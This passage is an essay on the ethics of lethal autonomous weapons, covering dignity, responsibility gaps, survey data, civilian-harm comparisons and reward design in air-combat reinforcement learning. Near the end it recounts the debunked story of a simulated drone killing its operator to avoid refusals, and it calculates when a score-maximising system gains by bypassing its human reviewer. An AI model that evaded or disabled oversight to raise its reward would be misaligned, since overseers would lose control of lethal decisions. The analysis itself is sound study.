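The example of the racist soldier supports the first premise less than it seems to. The soldier kills out of hatred, which is a bad reason, and a machine does not have bad reasons. People may also suspect that he will start breaking the rules once no one is watching. The sociopath is a fairer comparison, but much of the reluctance to arm him probably comes from the same suspicion, even though the example stipulates that he can be trusted.

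A frightened conscript is a harder case for the argument. He fires because his sergeant is shouting at him, not for any moral reason. If his country is defending itself, most people would say that this justifies the killing. They might pity him, or blame the state for conscripting him, but they would not usually say that the enemy soldier suffered a special wrong because the conscript gave no thought to whether the killing was right.

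If the conscript's side can supply his reasons, the people who deploy a machine can presumably supply reasons too. A commander who launches drones to stop an armoured column before it reaches a town has a moral reason for doing so, and the drones are her means. A defender of the argument can answer that her reason covers the mission but not the choice of one man over another, which the software makes an hour later on facts she never saw. This answer is good when a weapon searches a wide area for a long time, but poor when it has four minutes to search a single field. As with dignity, the strength of the objection depends on how much the commander left for the software to decide.

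Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that sending the machine is wrong, other things being equal. If the machine would spare a great many lives, that might outweigh the wrong of sending it. So the argument gives a reason against autonomous weapons however accurate they become, but it does not by itself support an absolute ban.

### The argument that some means are evil in themselves

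Justifying an absolute ban requires a claim like the one in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Wallach, 2017), which calls offensive autonomous weapons *mala in se*, Latin for "evil in themselves". Rape and biological weapons are also in this category, and no military advantage excuses them. Wallach wants states first to adopt the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, and then to argue about borderline weapons. Under this principle, designated personnel would have to authorise each killing in real time.

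Wallach gives four grounds: machines cannot discriminate between targets, have no empathy, cannot judge proportionality, and cannot be responsible for what they do. Discrimination and proportionality are matters of performance, and those objections would not apply to a weapon that made no mistakes. Lack of empathy does not distinguish these machines from artillery shells. Responsibility is a large, separate question. On Wallach's grounds, then, most of the evil lies in what machines currently do badly, and an act that is wrong for that reason is not evil in itself.

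Some of Wallach's exceptions are also hard to reconcile with the view that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. He can consistently exempt missile defences, because they do not kill anyone. But he also expects that people would accept autonomous weapons used to protect refugees, and he leaves open whether to allow them in combat zones without non-combatants. Nobody proposes allowing biological weapons to protect refugees. If a good purpose or the absence of non-combatants can make autonomous weapons acceptable, the wrong must lie in their likely consequences.

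Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) offers a better foundation and acknowledges its limits. Sparrow argues that even enemies owe each other a minimum of respect, and that killing them with autonomous weapons fails to show it. The strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a means soldiers use to kill, whether its use shows disrespect depends largely on convention. Similarly, customs for handling corpses differ widely, but soldiers do wrong if they deliberately desecrate one, knowing what that means to the other side. Sparrow thinks this weaker foundation is still enough to justify a prohibition. But it makes the wrong depend on what people take such weapons to express, which can change. Wallach accepts something similar when he observes that the ancient Romans did not consider slavery evil.

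### Which weapons the objections cover

None of these arguments applies to every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles kills nobody, so there is no victim to disrespect. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) sets out the case of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty ban, and exempts missile defence because the target is not human.

A drone that hunts tanks is a harder case. Its target profile describes a machine, but a tank usually has three or four people inside. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest, so tank-hunting drones would be restricted but not banned. The arguments from dignity and moral reasons do not support this distinction, because the drone kills the tank's crew just as it would kill an infantryman. Heyns thinks a person is even more clearly reduced to an object when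 the victim is incidental. Wallach would require live authorisation for any target that might have people in it. There are practical reasons to treat tanks differently, such as how easy they are to recognise, but these concern the risk of mistakes rather than whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill.

Some versions of the objections also apply to people who kill at long range. The argument about moral reasons does not, because a bomber crew or a drone pilot can act for moral reasons, but parts of the dignity argument do. Heyns suggests that a soldier who risks his own life shows some respect for the life he takes, and he concedes that any unmanned aircraft already compromises this. A pilot at seven thousand metres cannot hear an appeal for mercy. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, through official authorisation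 and routine. Bomber crews and missile officers have worked under both for decades, and the paper claims that autonomous weapons amplify them.

Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this consequence. Writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, an antiwar organisation, Acheson objects that armed drones have already taken people too far from the use of force, and calls for a ban on all military AI. The position is consistent, though few governments would consider it. Campaigners who accept remote killing by people but oppose letting machines decide to kill have to explain the moral difference.

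Wallach approaches the same problem differently. He imagines a walking robot that carries explosives to fixed coordinates. The site was a military outpost when the robot set out, but it has become a makeshift hospital by the time the robot arrives. Strong human control would require someone to check the site before the robot explodes. But as he says, a cruise missile may be equally impossible to redirect, so a ban on "dumb" autonomous weapons would also ban missiles that many armies own. He predicts that states will demand a definition that excludes their existing weapons.

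### The Martens clause and public conscience

Some lawyers think a widely shared moral reaction can have legal force by itself. They rely on a sentence that the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference in 1899. Delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, and they did not want anyone to read the gap in the treaty as permission to act without limits. Under the modern version, in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

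In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns relied on both phrases. He took humanity to support the need for a human decision, and he wrote that the clause prohibits weapons that run counter to public conscience. On a narrower reading, the clause only restates that customary law still binds states when treaties are silent, so an opponent of a weapon must also find a customary rule against it. Britain argued for roughly this reading in 1995, in the International Court of Justice's proceedings on nuclear weapons. In its 1996 opinion, the court called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not hold that nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. The clause is therefore unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons without a treaty or settled state practice.

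It is also unclear whose conscience counts. Campaigners cite opinion polls, open letters and government declarations. Lawyers looking for customary law give most weight to governments, because custom comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires. Polls may influence governments but are not a source of law.

Public opinion can have indirect moral weight, although a majority cannot make an act right or wrong, as the history of slavery shows. If disrespect is partly conventional, as Sparrow thinks, then whether a weapon is disrespectful depends partly on what people take its use to express. Citizens also have a claim to be heard about killing done by their state in their name. Heyns adds that law protects deeply ingrained psychological concerns as well as logic, so intuitive revulsion deserves some attention.

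### What people in nine countries think

The public may not feel this revulsion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data.

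Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Separate questions measured principled opposition, including agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers for six of the countries.

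| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | "Machines should never…" (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
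| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average score fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would be right for a scale that began at 0.) Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support, so opinions varied much more within countries than between them.

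Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how well each attitude predicted support for the six uses together, holding the other attitudes constant. Respondents who scored one point higher on a seven-point measure of AI's benefits to society gave ratings 0.45 points higher on average. One extra point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force, was associated with 0.17 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had an estimated association of −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive (0.10 per point), perhaps because they expected rival states to use it.

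Principled opposition did matter for the autonomous system considered alone. In an analysis they had not preregistered, the researchers compared the effects of a typical difference between respondents in each attitude. The coefficient for principled opposition was −0.17 for the autonomous system, compared with −0.02 for the six uses together. The coefficient for seeing benefits in AI was still over four times as large in magnitude, at 0.74. These associations come from a single survey and do not show that one attitude causes another.

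Americans on average agreed strongly (6.05) that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet they rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention slightly favourably (4.31), as the last two columns of the table show. Some of this gap may come from the wording. The question described a defence system, and "enemy units" might make people think of vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that ratings of an offensive weapon would have tracked principled opposition more closely. People also tend to agree with statements that sound principled. Many had no view of the autonomous system. In the United Kingdom, 233 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate it, while only 66 did not respond to the statement about machines.

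Campaigners could cite the last column as the dictate of public conscience, while arms manufacturers could cite the column beside it to support their own case. Together, the answers suggest that people prefer human control over killing but do not generally find its absence abhorrent. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more experience of these weapons or of the wars in which armies use them.

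### Whether a machine could ever qualify

Heyns writes that machines "by their very nature can never" understand the importance of life. This claim covers every possible machine, and he does not argue for it at length. It might not hold for a future machine that understood what a death is, could treat a child's presence as a reason to hold fire, and could refuse an order. *Warfare* calls a weapon with something like moral agency "a loop of its own" and notes that none exists.

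The third premise of the argument about moral reasons would be false for such a machine, so the argument would not apply to it. Wallach concedes that if robots become ethical actors who can answer for their conduct, people will have to debate whether they are still machines and whether they should have some form of legal personhood. Much of the dignity argument would no longer apply either, because the machine would be considering a particular person in a particular place and could show mercy.

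Heyns would probably still object. He thinks people would not accept a computer as a judge even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human judge's, because justice is "ultimately a strictly human affair". He also objects that machines are not mortal. But mortality cannot be the whole explanation, since a drone pilot far from the battlefield risks nothing in the fight either. And if understanding is what matters, it is hard to see why only humans could have enough of it. Sparrow's appeal to convention could rule out even a morally perceptive machine for as long as people saw being killed by one as degrading, but it could not support a permanent prohibition, because conventions change.

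A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to check whether a machine understands a moral argument. A system trained on human writing can produce a sensible one either way. People also judge each other's understanding from words and behaviour, but they can rely on a shared biology and upbringing as well. An army that wanted to use the machine would also have a strong incentive to certify it. Rejecting all evidence from words and behaviour, as Heyns seems to in the case of the judge, makes the objection impossible to answer, but accepting it too readily may mean arming a machine that only imitates understanding.

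The machine would also create a moral problem that present weapons do not. If it could understand killing and object to it, ordering it to fight might be a form of conscription. Its makers could prevent disobedience by building it to fire whenever ordered, but then it could not choose to spare an enemy, as Stigler did.

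## Responsibility for machine killing, and the claim that machines would kill fewer innocents

When a soldier shoots prisoners, a court can try him, and sometimes the officer who gave the order. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom a court could try if a machine did the killing. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has correctly identified that the soldiers want to surrender and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops.

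### Sparrow's argument by elimination

The programmer is an obvious person to blame, but if she warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on the risk. Sparrow also thinks that a system that learns from experience may act on experience it gained long after she finished working on it. Blaming her would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

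The officer who launched the aircraft seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for the autonomous weapons of his day. He thinks the rule becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack but don't determine it.

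The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can blame someone only if we can imagine punishing them, and that punishment must make them suffer in a way we could pity. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would be as bad as a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow holds that somebody must be answerable for deaths in war. If no one is, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. Courts would also have nobody to prosecute, which would remove one of the few restraints on how armies fight. He accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result and concludes that using them would be unethical.

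A responsibility gap is a wrongful outcome for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The idea comes from a paper about civilian machines, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the principle that people can be held responsible only for what they can control. A machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as the manual states, the user is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the maker is. When a machine learns in use, its manual goes out of date. Matthias describes an office lift that adjusts itself by reinforcement learning and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Such a system learns partly by making mistakes, so the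 maker can't remove them all without stopping the learning.

Matthias's responsibility gap arises when a machine changes after delivery, and Sparrow's when a machine has something like purposes of its own. Most weapons in use today fit neither description. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, people chose where to send the drone and what kind of object it would attack, so they are clearly responsible, even though it may be difficult to identify them.

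### What a careful commander can be blamed for

Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison counts against his argument. Joseph Kony's militia, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in Uganda and armed them, and hardly anyone doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. Handing a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent is negligent, so the lack of competence is a reason to hold the person who delegated the task responsible.

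In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, reports the same reply from defenders of these weapons, who see no gap between criminal intent and criminal negligence on the part of whoever launches one. But an officer might kill a family without intending to or neglecting anything, if she used a well-tested weapon in the conditions its makers specified, after checking the area. *Warfare* finds the operator a better candidate for blame than the tool, but grants that blaming her can seem unfair when the machine acts unpredictably.

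Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, and argue that this is normal for engineered products. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and temperatures, an inspector checks it, and drivers are expected to obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when the posted limit was five, the driver is. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps no one is, because building a stronger bridge would have used money better spent elsewhere. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. For a weapon, it might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants.

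Simpson and Müller reject the idea that the lowest total of deaths settles how much risk may be imposed on people who never agreed to it. They borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people at higher risk could fairly object that they are being endangered to make everybody else safer.

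Simpson and Müller argue that whether an army protects its soldiers by endangering enemy civilians when it replaces those soldiers with machines depends on whether the civilians' own risk rises or falls. They require that a force with autonomous weapons be less likely to wrongly kill a civilian than an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. If both conditions hold, the soldiers gain more than the civilians do, but the civilians are safer too. Similarly, a dam makes a valley that floods every few years safer, even though the dam might burst.

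Matthias had rejected this kind of answer in a footnote. He wrote that having 97% of lifts run close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with responsibility. He is right that an average doesn't explain why a particular person died, but it can help us judge whether anyone did wrong by sending the weapon. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) separate four things that people may want when they ask who is responsible: someone who deserves blame, someone who can explain what happened, officials who answer to the public, and someone with a duty to prevent the harm beforehand. A tolerance level deals with blame and gives regulators and engineers their duties in advance. It doesn't explain what happened if nobody can work out why the model classified a tractor as a tank.

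States could also assign liability in advance, for example by promising to compensate every civilian family no matter who was at fault. Simpson and Müller note that the law can make someone liable for each failure without implying moral blame, and that this might push armies towards safer weapons. This works for compensation, but it doesn't justify imprisonment. Sparrow objects that a commander named as the responsible person may be punished for something she couldn't control, and announcing the rule beforehand gives her no more control. The Geneva negotiating text also addresses accountability, but a treaty clause cannot settle who deserves blame.

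### When the weapon has changed since its test

Suppose that a weapon passes its tests in April, learns in use all summer, and kills a farming family in August.

A promise of compensation is unaffected, because the state owes the money whether or not anyone could have foreseen the deaths.

The reply that the commander accepted the risk needs to be modified. She knew the weapon would change but not how, so she never accepted a risk of any particular size. We can still blame her for releasing a weapon whose error rate nobody knew. Much of that blame belongs to the people who certified the weapon and issued it to her, and nearly all of it would if they hadn't told her that it rewrites itself. This is a serious charge against identifiable people, so Sparrow's conclusion that no one is responsible doesn't follow.

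The argument from tolerance levels fails, at least as it stands, because the model has changed since testers measured r₂ in April. Simpson and Müller point out that regulators license a drug as a type, since every pill is the same, but have to inspect bridges one by one. Copies of a frozen model are like pills. Once each copy learns from its own flights, they become more like bridges, and testers can learn little about one copy by testing another. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* calls fielding weapons that can alter their own programming "foolhardy".

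Engineers could try to test the learning process instead. They might put a few hundred copies through different simulated campaigns and measure each copy's errors at the end. This would give a new estimate of r₂, but only for campaigns like the simulated ones.

Simpson and Müller instead conjecture that people lose responsibility for a machine when it can revise its own goals, which most learning weapons cannot do. But a drone with the fixed goal of destroying tanks may still learn to classify combine harvesters as tanks. Under this conjecture, its makers remain responsible for it, even though the tolerance level they tested it against has become meaningless.

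### The case for sending machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could make wrongful killings rarer. His argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) relies heavily on how badly people behave in combat. In a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Some 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would turn in a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Very angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

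A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it need not shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified. Arkin also mentions the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they heard to fit that expectation, although the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing. Arkin thinks a machine could avoid this mistake, combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and perhaps report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

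The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but it did not measure how often they kill unlawfully, and Arkin has no comparable figure for robots. His list of reasons why people kill civilians also includes ethnic cleansing and terror as a strategy. Leaders choose those policies, and a machine without hatred would carry them out like any other order unless someone had built it to refuse. Soldiers sometimes balk, and to show how hard it is to make people fight, Arkin cites Second World War interviews in which only 15% of the men had fired at the enemy. Historians have disputed that figure, but machines would lack whatever reluctance soldiers felt, which must have saved some lives.

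Arkin's own claims are more modest than the ones other people use them to support. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow situations alongside human troops. The unsolved problems he lists include recognising people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

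Another argument for delegation is based on an army's duty to its own soldiers. Bradley Strawser, one of the three philosophers who argued that killing requires moral reasons, had earlier defended the principle of unnecessary risk. Other things being equal, a commander who orders someone to achieve a good end should not expose them to a risk of death that doesn't help achieve it. If a robot can clear a mined road, the commander shouldn't send a sapper. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies. The principle assumes a just cause, so an aggressor can't use it to justify bombing without risk to its own side.

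Strawser was writing about drones with human pilots. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses his principle to argue for autonomous weapons, on the grounds that such machines take their goals from us. But Strawser told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, that a morally responsible human has to be involved. The principle alone gives little reason to make drones autonomous, because a pilot in Nevada is already safe. Autonomy protects soldiers mainly where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, or where crews have to work close enough to the front for the enemy to find and attack them.

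### What a fair comparison would measure

Arkin's argument depends on the machine obeying the law of war better than people would in the same job. This is close to Simpson and Müller's requirement that r₂ be lower than r₁. No army has published figures that would settle whether machines meet this condition, and the data on civilian harm since the US military adopted Maven concern software that advises people.

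Whether machines would kill fewer innocents than people depends largely on which people they are compared with. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint is the easiest to outperform. A remote operator with the same cameras and recognition software as the machine is not in danger, so she too can wait until she is sure, though she may be slower and needs a communications link. If she kills fewer civilians than the autonomous weapon does, the benefits that Arkin describes come from better sensors and safer operators, and do not justify taking the decision away from her.

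A fair test would give each arrangement the same task, the same orders and an enemy trying to deceive it. Testers would count civilians killed, soldiers attacked after surrendering, and missed targets. Without the last count, a weapon that never fired would get a perfect score. The test would also have to be long, because every copy of a model has the same fault, while soldiers make different mistakes from one another. A model can therefore perform well for several months and then make many errors in a single day.

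Autonomous weapons may kill fewer civilians per attack but more in total if armies use them more often. Russell points out that the claim about accuracy assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. Suppose piloted drones make 1,000 attacks and kill an average of 0.1 civilians per attack, or 100 in total. Autonomous drones that halve the rate but make 3,000 attacks will kill 150. Whether this is worse depends on what the extra 2,000 attacks replaced. If the army would otherwise have shelled the same villages, total civilian deaths may have fallen.

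### Cheaper war for one side

The number of attacks also depends on how many wars there are. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons do not increase civilian casualties. They still expect more wars, because a government that loses few of its own soldiers faces less political backlash for attacking. They argue that better weapons make this problem worse. A weaker country that cannot kill the invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism against the invader's civilians. Crimes also become easier to hide when fewer people are on the battlefield.

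McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, noted that remotely controlled weapons appeal to democracies, whose leaders may want a war that citizens don't think is worth dying for. Soldiers can also refuse to fight in an unjust war, and a government that needs fewer soldiers has less to fear from their refusal. Simpson and Müller call the objection serious but don't answer it.

If autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths in each war by a fifth, a 25% rise in the number of similar wars would cancel the benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody can predict either number with any confidence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely mostly on historical analogies, but Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so fear of casualties does not restrain every government. Fewer military casualties can also help the side that is in the right. A small country might deter an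 invasion that it couldn't otherwise resist, and other states might be more willing to stop a massacre.

Body armour and field hospitals also reduce the number of soldiers who die in war, and no one wants to abolish them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend keeping a significant human presence on the battlefield, partly so that aggressors continue to risk their own soldiers' lives. This conflicts with Strawser's principle because it leaves soldiers in danger to restrain their government. Preventing unjust wars might justify that danger, but a government planning such a war is the least likely to follow the recommendation. The threshold argument seems to matter most for forces that could invade or occupy a country with hardly any soldiers, and much less for weapons that can only defend.

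### Mass killing by small groups

Russell thinks the dispute about accuracy has distracted both sides from a greater danger. He describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since none needs a pilot, someone could launch them all together, with instructions to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of one ethnic group. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave the buildings standing. And because an attacker could go gradually from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, other countries would have no obvious threshold to enforce.

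By comparison, CSIS counted three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone. At that rate, ten thousand simultaneous strikes would take 30,000 to 60,000 people, any of whom might refuse or warn the police. Massacres have usually required many willing participants, but autonomy would let a few people with a lot of money carry one out.

Russell presents the container of a million drones as speculation, and the scenario leaves out some difficulties. Small drones have short ranges and weak batteries, people can shut doors and windows, and an attacker would have to buy or build the drones without attracting attention. But a much smaller attack would be much easier to prepare, and *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* notes that civilian technology already supplies most of the parts. Greater accuracy would not reduce this danger, because a terrorist can tolerate many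 misses and could use better recognition of faces or clothing to pick out victims.

Military purchases make autonomous weapons easier for terrorist groups to get, because armies pay for mass production, which lowers prices, and lose or sell some of what they buy. One army's restraint would not, however, stop a terrorist group from writing its own software. Russell discusses a limited ban that would set a minimum size and explosive load for autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration against small exploding projectiles. The ban would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. He thinks it would be better than nothing, but worries that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that a black market in the smaller weapons would develop.

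### Different answers for different tasks

These considerations lead to different answers for different autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller think their conditions could be met in the air, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited country. *Robots and Respect* also concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in such restricted settings is stronger than critics had allowed. Simpson and Müller also give the example of the pickup trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State drove in Syria. This example is less convincing because other militias drove the same kind of truck, and camera images cannot show which side a driver is on.

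The table applies the comparison to five tasks. The judgements are provisional, since no one has measured r₁ and r₂ for any of them.

| Task | Machine compared with people | Wider danger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles over open sea | People are often too slow, and the targets carry no one | Small | Delegate, with a crew that can switch the gun off |
| Hunting tanks for an hour in an evacuated strip, with a frozen model | The machine could match people if tests confirm it | Moderate, and greater for an invading force | Delegate if it passes, within strict limits of area and time |
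| The same hunt with target recognition that learns in use | Nobody knows the current error rate | Moderate, and harder to foresee | Do not delegate until engineers freeze and retest it |
| Attacking armed people in an inhabited town | People are likely to judge conduct and surrender better | Moderate | Do not delegate |
| Attacking individuals with cheap miniature swarms | Accuracy does not settle the matter | Mass killing by small groups | Forbid, even if the weapon is accurate |

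*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* would put the burden of proof on whoever asks for an exception. That seems right for tasks that endanger people, because the army has test data that civilians lack. An exception would also have to lapse when conditions change. If families return to an evacuated strip for the harvest, a tank-hunting drone there is working among civilians again, even if its software has not changed.

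## Training systems that are rewarded for killing, and proposals to forbid it

An army that hands an attack to software must also choose how to train it. A model that recognises tanks learns from labelled pictures, without being rewarded for attacks. But labelled pictures can't teach a program to outmanoeuvre an enemy and choose when to fire, so researchers often train programs for these tasks by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The program earns points, some of them for destroying aircraft or vehicles that would have people inside in a real war.

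Critics worry that a system rewarded for killing will earn those rewards in ways its designers never wanted, perhaps by bypassing the people who could stop it. They also worry that training a general-purpose model to kill might make it more harmful in everything else it does.

### Points for a kill

Air-combat researchers publish the rewards they use to train their programs. In *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), a simulated fight between aircraft, a program earns 200 points for shooting down an opponent and loses 200 if a missile destroys its own aircraft. It also earns smaller rewards for pointing its aircraft at the enemy and staying within range, and loses up to a point at a time for flying dangerously low. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a program that learns only to attack. Its "kill reward" increases the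 closer it is to directly behind its target when it attacks.

A program rewarded only for kills learns poorly. At first it flies almost at random and may go through thousands of fights without hitting anything, so the training procedure has nothing to reinforce. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and deducts 1,000 for defeat, but also adds small rewards throughout the fight for holding a good position.

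*DRG-MAPPO* (2026) scores kills, deaths, wins and losses separately, and also scores position using the formula (1 − θ/π) × e^(−d/D), where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy, and D is the maximum range. An aircraft flying straight at an enemy at half the maximum range earns e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, at each step. At the same distance, it earns half as much flying at right angles to the enemy and nothing flying directly away. These rewards add up over a long fight, so the program may owe much of its skill at killing to the rewards for position.

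The reward is only a number used in training. A program that receives a reward of 200 for a kill doesn't necessarily enjoy killing. It may also have no information that aircraft carry pilots, because the simulator may not represent pilots.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story about rewarding an AI system for killing is a thought experiment that many people mistook for a real test. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, the Air Force was training a simulated drone to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. The drone got points for destroying sites, and the operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed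 the communication tower the operator used to send the refusals.

None of this happened, even in a simulator. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. An Air Force spokesperson denied running any such simulation, and PolitiFact also rejected the story. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that.

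The story leaves out important details. If the software could not release a weapon without the operator's permission, the drone could not have attacked the operator unless the operator agreed. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own limits, and why its designers would only subtract points for an attack on their own side when they could have blocked it. A program that learns by trial and error would learn to attack the operator only if the simulator included an operator whom a missile could kill, the refusals stopped after the operator's death, and the program hit the operator by chance often enough for training to reinforce it. A more advanced system that could predict the consequences of its actions might find this tactic without trying it first.

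Hamilton's example is more convincing about penalties. In the story, the designers penalise one way of silencing the operator, and the drone uses another they had not thought of.

### When asking a person earns more points

Whether a system gains by bypassing its human reviewer depends on how its designers score its actions. Suppose a correct strike earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 40, and holding fire earns nothing. Also suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time for both lawful and unlawful targets.

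If the system is 70% confident that a target is lawful and strikes without asking the reviewer, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −5 points. If it asks, there is a 56% chance that the target is lawful and the reviewer approves it (0.7 × 0.8), and a 6% chance that the target is unlawful and the reviewer approves it (0.3 × 0.2). Asking is worth 5.6 − 2.4, or 3.2 points. At 95% confidence, acting alone is worth 7.5 points and asking only 7.2, because the reviewer loses more points by blocking lawful strikes than it saves by blocking unlawful ones.

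| System's confidence | Acting alone | Asking the reviewer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | −1.6 | Hold fire |
| 70% | −5 | 3.2 | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 6.4 | Ask |
| 95% | 7.5 | 7.2 | Act alone |
| 99% | 9.5 | 7.8 | Act alone |

In this case, a system that maximises its score has a reason to defer to the reviewer only while its confidence is below about 94%, even though the reviewer is just as good above that level.

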